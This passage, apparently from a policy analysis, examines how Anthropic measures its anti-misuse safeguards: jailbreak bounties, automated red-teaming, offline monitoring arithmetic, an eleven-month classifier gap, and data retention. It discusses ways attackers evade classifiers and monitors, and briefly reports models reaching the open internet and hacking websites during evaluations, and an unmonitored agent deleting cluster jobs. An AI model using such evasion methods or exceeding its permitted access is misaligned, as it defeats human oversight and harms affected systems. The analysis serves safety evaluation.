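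The bounty makes cheap, widespread sales risky. If someone sells a jailbreak to 20 people for $5,000 each, any buyer who can join the programme could report it and try to collect $45,000. Anthropic would then fix it, and the other buyers would lose what they had paid for. Anthropic argued similarly that black-market sales were unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the seller would have to find buyers who would all keep the secret. This deterrent works better against casual buyers than against a well-funded group that can pay for exclusive use.

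Anthropic acknowledged that its bounty could become less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid. It promised to compare the two values, partly through its threat intelligence vendors. The published Safeguards Report gives no market price, so outsiders can't tell whether a period without reported jailbreaks means that nobody found one or that someone sold one elsewhere for more. A developer could address this in its threshold by stating the highest outside price that it knows of and disregarding any such period in which the bounty paid less.

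### Automated red-teaming

In a comparison completed in October 2026, Anthropic ran its automated red-teaming system on the eight bounty questions about biological weapons, against three generations of production classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

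This is Anthropic's own claim, and the company has promised a longer account. The announcement does not include the number of queries the system sent or the amount of computing power it used. It also compares the best result on each question, so the system could have used a different attack for every question without finding a universal jailbreak. The time comparison could mislead too, because the bounties stayed open for weeks or months, but the people who succeeded may have worked on them for only a few dozen hours.

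Even with these doubts, the best human submission to the bounty was a poor guide to the best possible attack. In 23 of the 24 combinations, a better attack existed than any that participants had submitted. They may have lacked the time or skill to find it, or some may have found it and not submitted it.

Automation also undermines thresholds based on human effort. Clymer and colleagues' safety case uses the hours skilled testers need to break safeguards to estimate how long those safeguards would delay an attacker. If an attacker can run a program like Anthropic's, 50 hours of skilled work might become an hour of setup and two days of waiting. The safeguards would still meet a 50-hour threshold in tests with people, but they would no longer delay that attacker much. Anthropic has not released its system, so most attackers probably can't do this yet. But the experts who broke the third version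 of the classifiers already had automated tools, and some bounty participants probably did too. Participants who attacked the production version averaged about 114 queries an hour, which would be hard to keep up by hand.

When attackers automate their search, a threshold based on blocked queries would be more reliable than one based on human time. Suppose an automated search needs 20,000 blocked queries to find a jailbreak, and the developer closes any account after 50. The attacker would need 400 accounts, however little human time the search took. A bounty can measure how many blocked queries a jailbreak takes, but it can't test the account limit, because participants get special accounts for making forbidden requests. The developer would have to test the limit separately. An attacker who could practise on a similar model elsewhere might also need far fewer queries.

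An automated system also removes much of the uncertainty about participation and pay, because no participant can leave or sell a discovery to someone else. A developer could run the same version every week with the same computing budget and require that it find no universal jailbreak within 48 hours. After improving the system, the developer could run the old and new versions side by side. If the old version succeeded faster than before, that would mean the safeguards had weakened, while if only the new version succeeded faster, that would mean attackers with similar tools had become more dangerous.

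The main risk is that the developer trains its classifiers on the system's attacks until the system stops succeeding. A pass would then show only that the classifiers could resist that system. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping one version of the system out of training, as researchers do with test data, and by asking an outside organisation to run its own attack system. The developer would still need human participants, who may know of methods that its system has never tried.

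## Background monitoring of live use

Bounty participants attack a copy of the system with questions the developer has chosen, so the developer has to examine real conversations to learn whether real users are getting forbidden help. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to do this with real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that would examine answers afterwards, and a procedure for responding to any jailbreak they found.

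### How a conversation passes through the layers

Suppose a user disguises a forbidden question about a pathogen. The blocking classifier scores the question and updates that score as the model writes the answer, so it can stop the answer partway through. It has to be fast because the user is waiting. If it blocks the answer, the developer can record the time, the account and the score. But if the disguise works, the user gets the answer and the blocking record shows nothing unusual.

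Later, a small, cheap model (Anthropic's plan suggested Claude 3 Haiku) scans the stored conversation. If it finds anything suspicious, a stronger model (the plan suggested Claude 3.5 Sonnet) examines the conversation more closely. Human reviewers take the cases that need judgement. When the developer confirms a new jailbreak, it retrains the blocking classifier. If retraining will take a while, the developer can adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

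| Layer | What it can record | Number it could give a review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | Blocked questions and answers | Block rate | Leaves out everything the classifier missed |
| Cheap later scan | Conversations that look suspicious afterwards | Flag rate | Nearly all flags are false if misuse is rare |
| Stronger model | Which flags it upholds, and why | Harmful answers that the blocker missed | Never sees what the cheap scan passed over |
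| Human review | Confirmed misuse and new jailbreaks | Confirmed cases per month | Intent is often unclear |

The number of harmful answers that the blocker missed would be the most useful measure for an operating threshold, because each one is a failure of the safeguards in real use. The block rate is the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider than for earlier models. The wider margin would raise the block rate even if users had not changed their behaviour.

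### The rare-event problem

Suppose that a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of harmful conversations. It also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every 1,000:

true flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags = 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, checking all of them takes more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

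If a second detector of the same quality examines only the flagged conversations, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 100 false flags and nine true ones remain. One flag in 12 is then correct, and a reviewer can check them all in about nine hours. The second stage needs little compute because it reads only a thousandth of the traffic.

By the same arithmetic, a review based only on the flag rate would almost certainly miss a tenfold rise in misuse. If harmful conversations rose from 10 to 100, the first detector would produce about 86 more flags. But chance alone makes a count of 100,000 vary by about 300 either way, and changes in what ordinary users ask about would probably move it much further.

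Confirmed cases give a clearer signal, since a rise from nine to 90 is obvious, but they include only the misuse that both detectors caught. Reading random unflagged conversations is almost useless for estimating how much the detectors missed, because misuse is so rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of these conversations and found them all harmless, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 30,000 of the 100 million were harmful.

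A better method is to run known jailbreaks through the monitoring system and count how many it flags. A developer's bounty gives it a steady supply of these. The developer could require, for example, that the system flag at least 90% of the past quarter's jailbreaks within a day. This would test the monitoring system against a prespecified threshold, but it would not measure how much misuse occurs.

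### Why detectors share their mistakes

Real detectors make correlated errors because they process the same text and are often trained on similar examples. If the first detector wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's conversation, the second probably will too. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 false flags come from work like this and that the second detector also flags half of those. That leaves 2,500 false flags, and the other 95,000 add only 95 more. About one flag in 290 is then correct, and the review takes about 217 hours instead of the nine it would take if the errors were independent.

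Misses are more dangerous when the blocking classifier and the later scan share them. If each misses 5% of harmful conversations independently, both miss only one in 400. If they miss the same conversations, the combined miss rate stays at 5% and the scan catches nothing the classifier missed. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, but attackers push it towards 5%, since the conversations that most need catching have already got past the classifier. A scan that catches 95% of known attacks may catch far fewer of these.

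Stages make fewer shared mistakes when they use different information. The later scan can examine a user's whole history, which the blocking classifier may not have time to read. Suppose an attacker needs 30 conversations and disguises them so that the scan has only a 30% chance of flagging each one. The chance of at least three flags is still 99.8%. If innocent users also have 30 conversations each, and the scan falsely flags 0.1% of conversations at random, only about four innocent users in a million will reach three flags. For 100 million conversations, reviewers would need to check about 13 innocent accounts.

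This method fits Anthropic's view that a novice would need dozens of queries over weeks. It works less well if the attacker spreads the questions over many accounts, and it fails if a single session is enough. It also doesn't help the vaccine researcher, whose conversations keep being falsely flagged because of the subject of the work.

### Anthropic's changes of priority

In May 2025, Anthropic said offline monitoring could be used to identify jailbreaks "being used in practice" and to "measure the rate of jailbreak discovery". That rate is r in the exposure formula, and the developer would measure it from real attacks instead of bounty reports.

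By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological and chemical misuse because it had not found the measure "actionable enough to prioritize". It gave no flag counts, error rates or review times, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. The rare-event problem is one likely explanation. Another is that Anthropic may already have been getting more jailbreaks from the bounty than it could fix quickly, so finding more would not have helped much.

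Either reason could justify spending the money elsewhere. But the change left Anthropic with less direct evidence about whether real users were getting past its classifiers. In the same Risk Report, it named the bounty and threat intelligence as its sources on what jailbreaks were available. Neither would reveal an attacker who found a jailbreak alone and told nobody. The company still monitored use by the trusted customers it had exempted from the classifiers.

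Offline monitoring has since become more prominent in other areas. Anthropic lists it among the extra layers that support Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on automated offline monitoring of the company's own use of its models, including during training and evaluations. At the end of that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that Anthropic had expanded this monitoring to cover most of the remaining agentic work its frontier models do inside the company. This internal monitoring looks for misbehaviour by Anthropic's own agents, so it does not show whether customers are getting help with weapons.

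In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi doubts that such monitoring would catch serious problems. He points out that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a large retrospective review uncovered this. A company can keep complete records and still miss problems that its detectors aren't designed to find.

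### Identical tests on every cloud platform

Some customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, where a configuration error could leave the classifiers off or out of date. Anthropic regularly sends identical batches of test prompts to both services and to its own platform, then checks that all three block the same content. It also periodically inventories its deployed models to check that each still has the protections it should.

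These tests take little effort to run and produce a clear result. If one platform lets through 1% of the prompts that the others block, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of revealing it. A complete outage would show up on the first prompt. How long an outage goes undetected depends on how often the tests run. If it starts at a random time, a daily test finds it after half a day on average, and a weekly test after three and a half days. Anthropic has not published the interval, which matters because outages also add to exposure.

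Agreement between platforms shows that the safeguards are consistent, but they could be equally weak everywhere. A test that looked only for differences would miss a new jailbreak that works on all three. The tests also cover only the platforms on the list. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that one setting switched off both biological blocking and the logging of alerts on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

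A monitor that reads only alerts can't distinguish a platform with a broken detector from a perfectly safe one. False positives are useful because they show that the detector is running. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a million harmless conversations should produce about 1,000 flags. If a busy platform produces none, the developer should assume that its detector is broken. A rule that triggers an investigation when flags fall too low would need only counts of conversations and flags.

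### Forums, black markets and stolen keys

Attackers also leave evidence outside the service. Anthropic pays threat intelligence vendors to search parts of the internet that ordinary search engines don't reach. The vendors look for jailbreaks, markets for jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, which let software use Claude through a customer's account.

Keys from exempted customers are the most valuable to an attacker because they remove the need for a jailbreak. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had them in February 2026, not counting government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions within large organisations only to individual employees who need them, instead of to everyone. This reduces the number of keys that would give a thief unguarded access.

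Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took an AI key from a company they had hacked and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account doesn't suggest that the key had a biological exemption, but if it had, three weeks would have been long enough for the kind of sustained help that Anthropic worries about most. A developer could set an operating threshold for how long a stolen key may remain usable, measured from the date of the theft if the developer can establish it.

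Searches of private forums are harder to interpret. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the vendors tried to get into private spaces but found no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether there were none to find or the vendors had failed to reach the places where people trade them. Sellers have good reason to exclude strangers, so finding nothing is weak evidence that none exist unless the developer also reports how many known markets its vendors entered.

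### What Anthropic caught in 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, propaganda and biological research. In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. These cases show that monitoring finds some serious misuse. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and did not present them as typical.

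Five cases concerned biology. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that automated classifiers flagged one of them in May, when a user asked for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user hid their location and tried less restricted models. A developer that counted only the refusal would have recorded a success and missed the user's continued attempts.

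Human review did not establish what the user wanted. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026), the application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The same experiments could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic banned their accounts but could not "assert that they intended harm".

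This makes "confirmed misuse" a poor measure for a threshold unless the developer defines it first. The total for these five cases would be zero if the developer counted only proven intent to build a weapon, and five if it counted all research that someone could turn to harm. Counting the forbidden answers that users received would avoid the question of intent and be closer to what the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

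Anthropic also ran a narrower search, covering 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", according to its account quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). The search found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some could also have served military ends. Limiting the search to suspect institutions makes the rare-event problem much easier, because a larger share of the traffic is likely to be worrying. But it works only for people the developer already has some reason to suspect, and the attacker in Anthropic's main biological scenario is a lone novice with no ties to such an institution.

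The safeguards on the older models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, whereas the five cases involved trained scientists. The cases are therefore weak evidence for or against Anthropic's 2025 figure for public jailbreaks, but they are better evidence about who is trying to misuse the models. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes the company's prediction that AI providers will increasingly see threats in real use that governments cannot. If so, monitoring could improve estimates of N, the number of people who attempt an attack.

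Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says these models' safeguards greatly reduce what they can do in harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may be the main reason, but users also had access to the models for only part of the period, and attackers who used them may have been better at avoiding detection.

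The cyber cases also show how fast monitoring has to be. In one, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so an overnight scan would have found them too late to prevent the theft. Anthropic estimates that building a biological weapon takes months, so a scan that took several days could still interrupt the work. On speed alone, offline monitoring suits biology better than cybersecurity, but Anthropic gave it less priority in biology. This is probably because cyber misuse is much more common, so a larger share of the flags is worth reviewing.

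### Privacy and no-retention agreements

Offline monitoring needs stored conversations, but some customers have no-retention agreements that require the developer to delete their questions and the answers once it has delivered the service. Real-time blocking still works for these customers because it checks text as it passes through, but the developer can't scan their conversations later.

Suppose a fifth of all traffic comes under such agreements. If misuse is spread evenly, a monitor with 95% recall will catch at most 76% of it. But attackers who know which accounts leave no records have a reason to steal a key to one of them. If they do, the share of misuse the monitor sees could be far lower than the share of traffic it reads.

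Customers have good reasons to insist on deletion. A hospital's conversations may contain patients' records, and a drug company's may contain research worth billions. Hackers can steal stored text and courts can demand it, whatever the developer's reason for storing it. Most of the people whose conversations monitoring exposes are also innocent, like those behind the 100,000 false flags in the earlier example. Scientists who expect strangers to read their questions may stop asking about dangerous pathogens, even when they are looking for cures.

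The case for keeping records depends on how slowly a biological attack develops. If each conversation looks harmless by itself, the developer can recognise the plan for an attack only by comparing conversations from several weeks, which it can't do if it deletes each one immediately. Deletion also prevents investigators from finding out what a user learned before someone raised the alarm. A modest loss of privacy for many people may be worth accepting to reduce the risk of a pandemic.

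As a compromise between keeping everything and keeping nothing, a developer could run the scan before deletion and keep only the conversations that the stronger model flags. It could also delete the text but keep the scores, and still notice an account with repeated high scores. These measures would protect most customers' text, but a detector built later could not examine the deleted text. The case for keeping full records is much stronger for customers with exemptions from the classifiers, because the later scan may be the only automatic check on what the model tells them.

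By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could strengthen its safeguards, but it did not include the findings in its announcement. Outsiders can't judge how much a month with no confirmed misuse proves without knowing what share of traffic Anthropic's offline monitoring covers. The company could publish that figure without revealing anything about customers' conversations.

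## Historical analysis of stored records

Live monitoring catches only what a developer's current detectors can recognise. When the developer later learns of a new jailbreak, builds a better detector or finds a gap in its safeguards, it can search old conversations for misuse it missed. The search can also show how long people used a jailbreak before the developer knew about it, which a bounty can't measure.

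The time a jailbreak was open before anyone reported it counts towards T, the average time open in the exposure formula. Suppose a bounty participant reports a jailbreak on 1 June and the developer closes it on 4 June, a remediation time of three days. If stored conversations show someone using the same technique on 10 May, the jailbreak was open for at least 25 days.

Exposure can last much longer than the response to it. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but The Next Web reports that the access path had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. According to Zvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the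 risk low.

### The steps of a search

1. The developer defines the period, from the first day on which the jailbreak or gap could have mattered until the day the fix took effect. For this it needs dated records of every model, classifier and setting in service.
2. It recovers the conversations from that period, with enough account information to link those that came from the same person.
3. It runs the new detector over them. It also needs a set of known harmful conversations, to measure how many the detector misses.
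4. It sorts the flagged conversations by origin and decides which groups to read in full and which to sample. The samples have to be random.
5. People who know the subject read the selected conversations and judge them against a written definition of misuse.
6. The developer revises its estimate of past risk, and of present risk too if the same fault could exist elsewhere.

It should settle the definition of misuse and the sample sizes before anyone sees the flags.

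Another company's accident can also prompt a search. Events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its records of old evaluation runs for unintended internet access, something it had not checked them for before.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The best-documented search concerns the human feedback platforms that Anthropic ran without biological classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

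The setting that had turned off blocking and logging of alerts was intended only for internal use. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors. Its August 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that worry the company. A footnote adds that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

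To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin | Flagged transcripts | Transcripts that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
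| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

### How much the search proves

The result for the group of 62 is fairly strong because staff read every transcript, but it depends on what they counted as "clearly" concerning.

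The red-teaming sample supports a much weaker conclusion. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is concerning, up to about 10% of the rest could still be, at 95% confidence. That would be as many as 34 of the 348 red-teaming transcripts that nobody read.

Anthropic had a reason to sample this group lightly, since it had asked these people to request forbidden material. But an attacker would have been hardest to notice in this group, and Anthropic itself named red-teaming as a job that an attacker could have taken. If one such person had left five transcripts among the 378, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 34% chance of including any of them. Reading the other 348 at ten minutes each would take 58 hours, which is little work for closing the most obvious gap in the search. Staff would also have to compare each transcript with the person's assigned task, because the text alone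 might not show whether a red-teamer had gone beyond it.

The larger uncertainty is how much Sonnet 5 missed. If it catches 90% of harmful conversations, it has a 1% chance of missing both when there are two. If it catches 50%, it has about a 6% chance of missing all four when there are four. If it catches 10%, it has about a 5% chance of missing all 28 when there are 28. These figures assume that misses are independent, but one attacker would probably use the same disguise repeatedly, and Sonnet 5 might then miss every conversation.

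There are two reasons to doubt that recall was very high. First, Sonnet 5 flagged only about nine transcripts per million exchanges. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of exchanges would have raised about 1,000 false alarms per million, or 133,000 in total. Sonnet 5 may be much more accurate than that, but a detector that reports only high-risk cases can also flag few transcripts because it leaves out doubtful ones. Second, the search covered what people wrote, so it could have missed someone who disguised a question to get past the model's refusals and received a harmful answer to a harmless-looking message.

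Zvi reports that a second stage in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its own agents reduces false positives about 185-fold, but that in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. These figures don't apply to the contractor search, which used a different system, but they show why a developer has to measure recall separately from false positives.

Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises to estimate Sonnet 5's recall by calculating what share of the exercises in which contractors asked for harmful biological content it flagged. To use invented numbers, if Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of 500 such exercises, its recall on them would be about 76%. The estimate might be too high for a real attacker, who would have more reason to hide, but it would be far better than no estimate. Anthropic could also run the blocking classifiers from that period over the old conversations to learn what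 they would have stopped.

Anthropic's conclusion rests partly on most of the conversations being short, but many short conversations can add up to the sustained help it worries about. The platforms recorded an average of 2,660 exchanges per person over the eleven months. Nearly all of these were presumably assigned work, but a search that evaluates each transcript separately could still miss someone who spread a project across 50 conversations.

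### Why Anthropic revised its February rating

In August 2026, Anthropic revised its February rating of the risk its models posed through chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The gap was still open when Anthropic published the original rating. Anthropic separately raised its current rating for misalignment to "low", mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

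It can make sense to raise a risk rating after a search that found no clear misuse, because the rating describes what could have happened. In February, tens of thousands of poorly vetted people could use models without the main safeguard.

Anthropic said that finding the gap suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If a fault this large could last eleven months, smaller ones could probably last as long. Zvi thinks undiscovered gaps are the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that the person had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak.

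Outsiders can't tell whether moving up one level was enough, because Anthropic has not set numerical boundaries for "very low" and "low". They also can't check the reading of the transcripts. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of Risk Reports, but the Trust had not requested one for this report. A reviewer with access to the 1,197 transcripts could repeat the most important part of the work in a few weeks.

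### What missing coverage does to a threshold

Most thresholds for safeguards describe how well the safeguards work where they are running. Let c be the share of attackers who face a working classifier, and let g be the chance that one of those attackers gets past it. If everyone else meets no barrier, the overall chance of getting past the safeguards is:

p = c × g + (1 − c)

Suppose that g is 10%. If one attacker in 100 reaches an unprotected platform, p rises only to 10.9%. If one in ten does, p is 19%, and if half do, it is 55%. Improving the classifier can never bring p below 1 − c. If one attacker in ten reaches an unprotected platform, lowering g from 10% to 5% reduces p only from 19% to 14.5%.

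The share of traffic on the unprotected route is a poor guide to c, because attackers look for weak points. The contractor platforms may have carried a small part of all Claude traffic, but any attacker who knew about them would have preferred them to the public service. They probably attracted few attackers only because the gap was secret. Anthropic could not have been relying on this secrecy, because it did not know about the gap either.

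An operating threshold should therefore include a condition on coverage, such as a limit on how many days any platform may run without proof that its classifiers work. Anthropic's 2025 figure for jailbreaks had no such condition. It allowed for classifier outages, but could include only those the company knew about.

### Which records survive

Anthropic could search the contractor platforms because it still had the raw transcripts, even though it had not recorded any flags. It had no such record of another incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was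 trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this.

Customers with no-retention agreements create the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic finished an internal report on retention in March 2026 and was supposed to follow it with either a new public goal or an announcement that there would be none. In May, the company decided not to set a goal, saying that it had begun a major project on retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would keep the work moving without a public deadline.

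Since 9 June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept customers' questions and the answers for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability on any cloud platform. It then deletes the text unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. By default, no employee can read the text, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

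Anthropic justifies the rule by pointing to attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a question until one works. Thirty days of records is plenty for finding an attack like that, but short for a biology project that takes months. If an attacker's project lasts three months and the developer discovers the jailbreak at the end, the developer can recover only the last third of the conversations.

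The period is also far too short for a gap like the one on the contractor platforms. If Anthropic had kept those transcripts for 30 days, a search in April 2026 would have covered less than a tenth of the gap. Keeping flagged conversations for longer would not have helped much, because the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording their flags. The rule also does not apply to older models, including those that Anthropic decided in 2025 were capable enough to need its stronger biological protections. Customers with no-retention agreements can still use these models without leaving any text to search.

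Many businesses objected even to 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI offered in August. The system checks related interactions for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, but OpenAI doesn't keep the customer's data. This could replace some live monitoring, but not historical analysis, which requires the text.

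Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from its retention requirement after pressure from business customers. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a default minimum retention period of 30 days, but the company was offering some eligible customers a temporary exemption for their own internal applications.

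Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option of storing the retained monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. This would permit historical analysis only if the stored data included the conversations themselves, Anthropic had a right to run new detectors over them, and neither the customer nor an attacker who had taken over its account could delete them early. Anthropic has not yet publicly settled these details.

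## When reviews happen and what they can change

A developer can review a deployed system on a schedule, after something changes, or before releasing something new. Scheduled reviews catch slow decline that no single event would reveal. Reviews after an event catch sudden failures, and reviews before a release catch safeguards that worked on the old product but don't suit the new one. A developer that relies on only one kind of review will miss much of what the others would find.

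### Anthropic's terms in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic committed to all three. Besides re-approving its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, Anthropic undertook in its Safeguards Report to watch seven conditions:

- whether the threat had changed, for instance because attackers needed less time with a model or because there were more of them
- whether every deployed model still had its classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response
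- whether the safeguards worked equally well on every product
- whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly available
- whether anyone had leaked the credentials of customers with exemptions
- whether the classifiers covered every subject of concern
- whether jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty paid, and how many people were actively taking part

If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards, its Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The officer also had to consider all seven conditions before the company deployed a new model, put an existing model in a new kind of product, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further.

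The list is well chosen because Anthropic's argument for its safeguards depended on each condition. But Anthropic set no numerical threshold for any of them. If active bounty participants fell from 100 to 60, the officer would have to judge whether the drop was material, and the 30 days would begin only if the officer decided it was. The 30 days also begin only when Anthropic learns of a change, so they did not start for the contractor platforms while nobody knew that their classifiers were off.

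Thirty days is also a long time to leave a jailbreak open, enough to use up most of a year's allowance at the 10% end of Anthropic's expected exposure. Anthropic could often act much faster. It reported that retraining a classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The 30-day limit probably makes more sense for slower problems, such as a bounty that no longer attracts skilled people.

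Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025, so the yearly re-approval was due by May 2026, but the company replaced the policy in February 2026.

### The Risk Report schedule

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to describe the safeguards and how effective they are, assess the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy changes since the previous report and any safety goals it missed.

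This is a clear improvement on a yearly re-approval that the company could do in private. The first two reports appeared in February and August 2026, a gap close to the longest allowed.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

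Both situations concern what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work, so a new universal jailbreak or a broken classifier would not by itself require an early report. Anthropic can also generally wait until the next Risk Report to disclose that it has departed from a practice it described. With a six-month interval and a 30-day gap before publication, a change made just after one report's cut-off date could go undisclosed for seven months.

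| Reason for the review | Anthropic's terms in 2025 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | Re-approve the safeguards at least yearly | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Something changes in service | Investigate and correct within 30 days of learning of a material change | No early report when safeguards weaken |
| A new model or product | Consider all seven conditions before a new model, product or form of access | Publish an analysis when a public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |

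Anthropic may still investigate such changes within days, as the 90-minute response to the stolen contractor key suggests, but its current policy sets no deadline that outsiders could hold it to.

### Choosing an interval

A lasting fault that starts at a random time waits half an interval on average for a review to find it, just as a classifier outage does between tests of the cloud platforms. If reviews take place every T days and never miss a fault, the only other delay is the lag of L days between the last data a review covers and the delivery of its findings:

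average delay = T ÷ 2 + L

If a review is published on its cut-off date, yearly reviews reveal a lasting fault six months after it arises on average, six-monthly reviews after three months, and three-monthly reviews after about six weeks. The August 2026 Risk Report came out about a month after its cut-off date. If Anthropic publishes every six months with the same lag, outsiders will learn of a lasting fault after four months on average and seven at worst, though Anthropic's own staff may know much sooner.

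Reviews also miss faults. If each review has an independent chance s of finding a fault, the average time from when it appears to when it is found is T × (1/s − 1/2), where T is the interval between reviews. With a 50% chance, that is 18 months for yearly reviews and four and a half months for quarterly ones. If reviewers leave a platform off their list every time, as Anthropic left out the contractor platforms in February 2026, the misses aren't independent and reviewing more often won't help.

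A fault that ends by itself is harder to catch. If it lasts 30 days, a yearly check of the system's current state has an 8% chance of catching it, and a quarterly check has a 33% chance. Reviewers therefore need to examine the records since the previous review as well as the system's current state.

The developer can use its operating threshold to choose the interval between reviews. Suppose one silent fault a year leaves the system as exposed as a universal jailbreak would, each review is certain to find the fault, and there is no other exposure. The developer must then find and repair the fault less than 73 days after it begins to keep exposure below 20% of the year, or less than 36.5 days after to keep it below 10%.

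| Time from discovery to repair | Longest interval at the 20% limit | Longest interval at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 136 days | 63 days |
| 30 days | 86 days | 13 days |

If repairs take five days, quarterly reviews meet the looser limit but not the stricter one. If the developer takes the full 30 days for corrective action, it would have to review the system about every two weeks to stay below 10%. A yearly review would fail under every combination in the table, because discovery alone would take half a year on average.

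The table leaves out other sources of exposure, so the system's actual exposure could be greater. It could also be smaller, because outsiders and automatic tests may reveal faults before the developer's scheduled reviews, which are the only means of detection the table includes.

Reviews held at fixed intervals also need to be frequent enough to keep up with new releases. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic's new models included Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. A review held every May would not have examined Fable 5 until about eleven months after its release. The August Risk Report could cover the June models but came too early for Fable 5.1. If the next report comes six months later, the first scheduled report to cover Fable 5.1 will be in February 2027. The policy does not require a separate analysis before then unless Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 significantly more capable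 than earlier models.

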